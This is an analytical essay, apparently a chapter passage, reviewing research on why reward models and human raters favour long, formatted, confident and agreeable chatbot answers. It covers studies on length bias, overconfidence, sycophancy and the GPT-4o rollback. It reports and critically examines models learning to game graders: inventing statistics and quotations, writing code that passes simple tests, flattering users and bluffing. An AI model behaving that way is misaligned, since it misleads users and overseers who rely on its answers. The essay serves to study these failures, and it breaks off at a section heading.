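DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, across the industry, average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for models without a reasoning mode and fivefold for reasoning models. We can't infer much from the fivefold figure about how much text users have to read, because much of a reasoning model's output is intermediate reasoning.

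### Bold text, lists, links and emojis

Formatting is easier to change than content, so a policy can readily exploit a grader's preference for it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) first looked for such preferences in existing comparisons. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers, and the differences for links and emojis were tiny. In about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, 42.8% of winners and 16.8% of losers contained bold text.

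Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually favours formatting more strongly than people do. They may be right, but these numbers probably exaggerate the difference. AlpacaEval compares every model with a GPT-4 baseline, so one strong model wrote a large share of the winning answers. If that model uses a lot of bold text, bold text will be common among the winners even if the judge is indifferent to it.

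A second test avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a feature, removed the feature, and had graders compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win. A grader with no preference would score 50%.

| Grader | Bold | List | Link | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
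| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 28.0% |

All five reward models favour bold text, but their other biases differ, most of all on emojis. Training against Skywork-Critic would push a policy to add emojis, while training against FsfairX would push it to drop them. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, has almost no bias for or against lists and emojis but still strongly favours bold. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to reduce other biases, and its preference for lists went up.

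No people judged these 200-pair sets, so the table doesn't show whether users would disagree with the graders. The graders' preference for lists, at least, seems to be widely shared, judging by Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs.

### What visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for

By 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena suspected that some models were climbing its leaderboard on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the rankings: length, headers, bold text and lists. With length as the only feature, the formula becomes

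$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z\right),\qquad z=\text{normalised }\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

The βs are the strengths of the two models, and γ measures how much length affects the vote. Dividing the length difference by the total length makes a 20-token difference matter much more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520.

The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual after normalising, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. This effect on any one vote is modest, but it was enough to move models several places in a closely packed ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from joint 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus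 rose from 16th to 10th.

Most of the apparent preference for lists was connected with length. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times the coefficient when it controlled for both. Answers with lists tend to be longer, and visitors seem to have been voting mainly for the length or for something that comes with it. A worked explanation, for example, makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and LMSYS couldn't separate the two effects because nobody varied length experimentally.

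*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the analysis. Length was still by far the largest factor, at 0.238. Tone had a small effect, and the number of emojis had practically none. Before adjusting for other features, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

That same month, a version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release reached second place on the leaderboard. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's announcement had mentioned only "an experimental chat version" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). A Meta spokesperson later described it as "a chat optimized version we experimented with", according to AI News.

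LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Under style control, the model dropped from second place to fifth, and the standard version of Maverick later entered at 32nd. The features that style control adjusts for therefore explain only part of the gap between the two versions. Tone probably explains some of the rest, since the experimental version also did worse when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for sentiment.

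The benchmark was gamed in this episode, but the voters did pick the chatty, decorated style for their own prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Developers also use such votes to train graders, as NVIDIA did when it trained its reward model partly on a set of Arena votes. A model that writes to suit such a grader is also writing to suit what some users chose, at least in a single comparison.

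### What people say they want and what they rate highly

People may vote for long answers without thinking that they want them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity, safety and helpfulness. The survey didn't ask about length or formatting. Each participant then held several conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

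Length predicted these scores better than any other feature the researchers measured. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and the order in which the answers appeared. The corresponding figures were 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length was smaller, at 1.84 points, but still larger than that of any other feature reported.

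Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, though these associations were weak. Nobody checked the answers' accuracy, so the data can't show whether the longer ones were more informative or only seemed so.

Participants' written comments are consistent with their scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used text-matching rules to find requests about length in the feedback. The rules detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%. The true numbers are probably much higher, since an independent coder's check found that the rules caught only about a fifth of either kind of request. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their scores. The requests were therefore a better guide to this preference than the survey, in which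 participants' relative priorities did not detectably predict how much they would reward length.

People also differed in how much they favored longer answers. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a participant's own scores, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would tend to score longer answers lower. A model that gives everyone the length most people like will regularly annoy this minority.

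PRISM is limited evidence about current chatbots because half of its answers were no longer than 57 words. Someone who wants more than 57 words may not want 600, and Qwen3-8B's answers averaged over 1,000 tokens even before Li and colleagues trained it.

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses data from a chat application run by Scale AI, a data-labelling company, where people can talk to many different models. The application occasionally offers a second answer from another model, and the user picks the better one and continues the conversation. This is about as close as a comparison gets to ordinary use. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Users also favoured answers with more formatting.

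These win rates compare unconstrained answers from different models, so length isn't the only thing that varied. The longer answer may have been a complete essay and the shorter one an outline. Scale AI's users even favoured answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people associate a wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the preference. The users were also an unusual group. Their median age was 31, and 89% had a college degree.

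### Padding, substance and repetition

People favour longer answers in Arena, PRISM and Scale AI's application but mostly reject them in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that the longer answer often offered something extra in the first three, unlike in the study's rewritten pairs. People seem to like the content that usually comes with length and to dislike length without it. If a reward model fails to separate length from content, as may have happened with jargon and expertise, a policy can earn reward by padding its answers.

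Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, the users of Arena and Scale AI's application were also judging answers to their own questions. None of these studies showed the same pairs of answers to both the person who asked and a stranger, so we can't tell from them whether asking the question makes someone more or less patient with a long answer.

Longer answers are therefore weak evidence that a model isn't giving users what they want. Padding is better evidence, as is added length that brings no improvement, like the doubling that Li and colleagues prevented.

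However, each of these votes and scores concerns a single answer, so they don't measure how tiresome a harmless writing habit can become when it recurs across many answers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied one such habit, the phrase "rather than", in research papers about language processing. Papers from 2026, many of them probably written with the help of language models, used it seven times as often as papers from 2019. Two of the researchers labelled examples without knowing which year each came from, and found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026.

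The phrase already irritated both annotators when they began, and they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Even so, about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them. Raters and reward models, however, tended to favour text that contained the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that comparing two single answers rewards the phrase each time but doesn't capture the annoyance of seeing it repeatedly. The same could be true of bold text and bulleted lists. A single vote for a neatly formatted answer on Arena wouldn't show that the voter might tire of the format after reading it every day for a month.

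## Why do confident answers get higher ratings?

Some users want long answers and others don't, so it is hard to say when a chatbot's answers are too long or too short. Confidence is easier to judge because few users would want to hear a mistake stated as fact, and researchers can compare how sure a chatbot sounds with how often it is right on questions with known answers.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model that is usually wrong can still be calibrated, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

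The confidence a model expresses can differ from the probability it assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the network may give the letter B a probability of 40%, but the user sees only the text, which might be "It's B", "I'm not sure, but maybe B", or a stated confidence of nine out of ten. Training can change this wording without changing the probability. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier findings that RLHF may sharpen the internal probabilities as well. Most of the evidence here concerns what models write, because raters and users can only respond to the wording.

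### What a confident mistake costs

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a game to measure the harm. Participants saw a question about a country's capital and an answer from an AI agent called Marvin. They could rely on the answer, which earned one point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up, which scored zero.

Suppose Marvin's answer has a 40% chance of being right. If it sounds certain, the participant relies on it and scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. If it sounds doubtful, the participant looks up the capital and scores zero. The doubtful wording is better for the participant, but a rater comparing the two has no points at stake and may not know the capital, so they could easily prefer the one that sounds more competent. Hedging every answer wouldn't help the participant either. If the answer had a 70% chance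 of being right, relying on it would earn 0.4 points on average, and a hedge that led the participant to look up the capital instead would lose them those points.

Real participants played 50 rounds each. When Marvin sounded sure only of correct answers and doubtful only of wrong ones, they made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was accurate again. A third group saw five correct answers with needless hedges. Their accuracy was 66% in the first 20 rounds but recovered to 98%. Overconfidence did more lasting harm than needless hedging, though the groups were small, with 25 people recruited for each.

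An answer without a hedge also sounds confident. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, people who saw only an answer's opening words relied on it about 90% of the time when it began with a plain "The answer is...", roughly as often as when it began with an explicit assurance.

### How raters respond to tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves.

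The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but by the researchers' count the cautious answers contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness correlated with the quality scores at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may come across as assertive. Earlier in the study, they estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded more for a wrong answer than for a refusal.

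Zhou and colleagues looked for the same preference in four public sets of comparisons used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Explicit certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters seem to have liked plain statements best, with a mild dislike of doubt and no particular liking for phrases like "I'm 100% certain".

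The reward model trained on these comparisons was much more averse to hedging than the raters were. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengthened ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged answers means the plain answer would be preferred more than 99% of the time. Raters had chosen hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the capital-city answers were short templates that varied in little except tone.

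Raters who can't check the facts have some reason to prefer confident answers. Zhou and colleagues also put multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots from 2023, in most cases asking them to express their level of confidence. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. But when raters' choices become a training signal, the policy can raise its score by dropping hedges without becoming more accurate, and its tone becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

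### Does training on the ratings make models overconfident?

Leng and colleagues asked models from before and after feedback training to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before the training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. The researchers suspected that the reward models were the cause, so they attached random confidence ratings to existing answers and had reward models score them. The reward models favoured an answer with a high confidence rating over the same answer with a low one, even when that answer was labelled as the worse of a pair.

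To measure calibration, the researchers used expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and 60% of them are right, its error is 0.3.

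Leng and colleagues report mixed calibration results, though they conclude that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse. For their Llama model, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. For example, on school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If a model's stated confidence were always 100%, its error would equal its share of wrong answers, which is 0.45 before training and 0.26 after. The Llama model's stated confidence was therefore near 100% both times, and its calibration improved only because it got more answers right. For the other model, Mistral-7B, most of the changes were small.

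Changing the reward had a clearer effect. In one of the researchers' two remedies, the reward for an answer with a stated confidence becomes

$$r=\hat{r}+2\,(\hat{r}-\Delta)\,(s-0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, Δ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point below average, claiming 90% confidence costs it 0.8 points and claiming 20% earns it 0.6. On the same maths problems, this reduced the calibration error to 0.15 with no loss of accuracy.

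The method doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct, because it uses the reward model's scores instead. It teaches a policy to sound confident when the reward model is likely to score the answer highly. This helps users only to the extent that the reward model gives correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones.

Fein and colleagues' tests of hedged answers showed that more recent reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. They also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each model scored highest. They then checked whether that label expressed higher confidence on questions where the model could pick out the correct answer. The correlation was about zero for the old DeBERTa model and between 0.07 and 0.35 for the four newer ones. The newer models therefore favour confidence somewhat more when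 it is warranted, but not reliably. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much of the bias against doubt passes to policies trained against such reward models.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Automatic checks can also encourage bluffing, even though they don't favor confident prose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example from May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

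Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language-model judge, whose instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a passable answer with invented facts.

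Their argument is about evaluations that developers try to do well on, but the same arithmetic applies to RLVR whenever a check gives one point for a right answer and zero for everything else. Such a check gives "I think it's B" full marks if B is correct, so it discourages abstaining but not hedging. Raters do discourage hedging. Training with both kinds of grader therefore rewards a model for answering every question and sounding sure each time.

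Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>t.$$

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, as in the Marvin game, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of nine. The right threshold for a user depends on how much a mistake would harm them. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to work this out for every application, so they would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds if these are clearly stated.

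Changing the scores wouldn't remove every error. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining already produces mistakes about facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. They expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. They also note that feedback training has reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions.

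### Approval rises and accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured people's approval of answers separately from the answers' correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. It had to choose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. A second model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

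Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a solution if it passed the problem's two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering tasks, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more when they were right, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

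| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

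Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

The trained question-answering model invented evidence that people found more convincing, including statistics and quotations, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote less readable code, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models were correct more often, and their mistakes fooled people far less often.

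Confidence is the clearest case so far of ratings rising without a benefit to the user. Longer answers may get higher ratings for something users value, but training a model to sound confident doesn't help a user who wants the right answer, and it makes that user more likely to accept a wrong one.

### How realistic was the experiment?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, it cut the stories off at 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. In a check using GPT-4o, they found that 86–88% of the questions no longer had enough text to determine the answer, so the policy could do little better than guess. The reward models received none of the story and could score only how plausible the argument sounded.

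Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes, this time using a newer model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full stories, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to explain most of the original model's failure to improve.

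They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would still accept more of the new model's mistakes. They also didn't rerun the other two versions. The programming version had a milder form of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. This is reasonable, since real raters often can't check an answer. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. This argument is weaker, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions whose answers had been cut away.

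The experiment seems to show that when neither the policy nor its grader can find the truth, training improves the policy's arguments but not its accuracy. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

The three-minute time limit is another reason for caution. Nobody could read a 5,000-token passage carefully in that time, and evaluators with an hour would surely have caught more mistakes. The limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't explain the increase by itself, but it may have made the increase larger. Commercial raters are often short of time too, and many users don't check answers at all.

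### Misleading people without meaning to

Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. This leaves open what the model was aiming at, if anything.

Training can make mistakes more persuasive just by selecting among them. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy and graders approve 30% of them, while the other half are smooth and graders approve 60%. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each style by its approval rate, two-thirds of the wrong answers will be smooth after one round and four-fifths after two. Graders, who approved 45% of wrong answers at the start, will approve 50% after the first round and 54% after the second. Real training is more complicated, but this process doesn't require the model to represent a grader or try to fool one.

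The programming results look more like evidence that the model tracks its graders, because its faulty programs passed tests that evaluators wrote later and the model had never seen. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict those tests. A simpler explanation is that the model had earned its reward by passing simple tests, and people also write simple tests, so a program that passes one set will often pass the other.

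Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activations. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. The model may still have had some internal sign of being wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a failure as showing only that a detector built for one kind of case didn't work on another.

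That paper also distinguishes reward hacking from deception. An invented citation can earn a good score because it makes an answer look well sourced and takes effort to check. Deception, strictly defined, requires a model to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on that difference. In most of the cut-off stories, the model had no way of knowing the right answer, so it can hardly have been hiding it. It may still have represented internally that the quotations it supplied were invented, but we can't determine that from people's approval ratings.

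## Do users want agreement, or do only graders reward it?

Agreement is a better candidate for user-pleasing behavior than length or confidence because it depends on who the user is. A model can write long, confident answers for everyone, but to agree with both a user who thinks modern art is lazy and one who thinks it is profound, it has to infer each user's opinion from what they wrote and give opposite answers. Users may also enjoy agreement, at least at the time, whereas few people would knowingly choose a confident mistake.

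Models respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models messages that invited agreement and counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate in all 14 models. The average increase was 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else barely changed the rate. The users in the study were invented.

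This is consistent with the models trying to please their users, but it doesn't show that they were trying to please anyone, since a model that tends to continue in the spirit of the preceding text would also echo its user. The user-pleasing explanation would be more plausible if users wanted agreement. If only graders wanted it, the explanation would also have to assume that the models were wrong about what users want.

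### What raters and reward models chose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to trace sycophancy to people's ratings. The study began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They gave an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. They also gave up correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

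All five assistants had trained on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had gathered. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the crowdworker's choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

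Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters when the other 22 are equal, so the weight for matching the user's beliefs accounts for differences in truthfulness. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on comparisons it was not fitted to, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

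Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. But its effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six points, so agreeing with the user would raise an even chance of winning to at most about 56%. Being truthful also helped an answer win.

Some of the agreement that raters rewarded was probably deserved, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accounted for this when they analysed HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The annotators for Community Alignment came from five countries and chose among four answers. The researchers used a language model to score how far each answer sided with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. Each margin in the table is the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer,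 minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Pairs with equally agreeable answers | Margin, all pairs | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Arena's visitors showed the opposite pattern, though some of these categories may contain only a little over 100 pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have no general taste for flattery. They add that a reward model could still learn to overvalue agreement from sound ratings. If most of the agreement in its training data is deserved, it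 may score agreement highly even where it is undeserved, much as reward models seem to favor jargon because it often accompanies expertise.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the choice between agreement and truth directly, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

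The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answer, because the bare correction gave no details and a similar grader had already picked the agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 candidates. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 had rated most likely to be true, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

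Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the explained corrections with the agreeing answers. They usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. As Sharma and colleagues note, they were not the users who held the misconceptions. The test therefore measures how often a persuasive answer fools someone other than the user, and is little evidence of how much users enjoy having their own mistakes confirmed.

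The reward model's scores also depended on what the user seemed to want. When Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them, the same reward model selected truthful answers more often. A grader can thus encode a rough estimate of what the user wants, and some of its preference for agreement may come from errors in that estimate.

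Some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, though sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Best-of-N selection with the reward model reduced two forms, but by less than when the model's input included the request for truth.

### Instructions that reward agreement

Language-model judges favoured agreement much more than people did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs. A judge's instructions can contribute to this even when their author doesn't intend it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 attractive qualities, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy to it, but the instructions for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

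They then trained a small Llama model against a judge that followed each set of instructions. The trained models failed to challenge claims that needed correcting in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for models whose judge favoured the opposite qualities and 37.9% for models whose judge had neutral instructions. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce it. When they chose qualities at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Still, the extra agreement in the first experiment came entirely from the grader's instructions, since no user had said they liked it.

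### Thumbs up

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 came closer to letting users do the grading, because it included a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its updates with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

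The combined update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' favourable reaction than to the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

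The update had reached everyone by Friday, April 25. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI decided by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's system prompt that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

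We don't know how much of the change came from the clicks, because neither explanation reports an experiment that removed only the new signal. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and says only that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and that this probably amplified the shift.

The episode does show that a grader can consist partly of users' combined feedback. Somebody who hates compliments will still receive them if enough other people clicked on compliments. A click also records how a person felt about one answer, usually before they had acted on it. If a model trained this way flatters a typical user, it could be relying on what it has learned about that user's tastes or about what earns clicks, since both would lead to the same answer. Its answers to a user with unusual tastes would be better evidence of which one it relies on.

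### What people like and what is good for them

A thumbs-up measures only what a user prefers in the moment. That can differ from what they would endorse on reflection, and both can differ from what is in their interest. Suppose someone has refused to go to their sister's wedding after a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether they were right. They might give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes their side, then wish a month later that it had mentioned how the sister would feel. Or they might never regret the advice and still be worse off, because they and their sister no longer speak.

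Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied momentary preference and some of the consequences. They first compared 11 models with people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes where the community had ruled against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The paper summarises these results as models affirming users "49% more often than humans", which seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

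For the Reddit figure, Cheng and colleagues used only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. Every disagreement with the community therefore counted as sycophancy, and a model answering at random would have scored about 50%. The result shows that the models were poor at recognising when the user was at fault, but it doesn't by itself show that they favoured the user. The advice requests are better evidence of that.

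The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute like those on Reddit, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions.

Affirmation made people surer that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

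Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source of these replies more and were more inclined to return to it. A developer who trained on such ratings, or tracked how often people came back, would have reason to make a chatbot more sycophantic.

These ratings compare being told "you were right" with being told "you were wrong". The experiments had no neutral reply, because people often read attempts at neutrality as approval. So we can't tell from the results whether people would prefer affirmation to a tactful reply that explained the other person's point of view.

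The evidence of harm is also stronger in the imagined disputes than in the real conflicts. In the imagined disputes, the community had already judged the person to be at fault, so greater certainty about being right was probably a mistake. Nobody independent judged the real conflicts, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

### Do users notice flattery, and do they mind?

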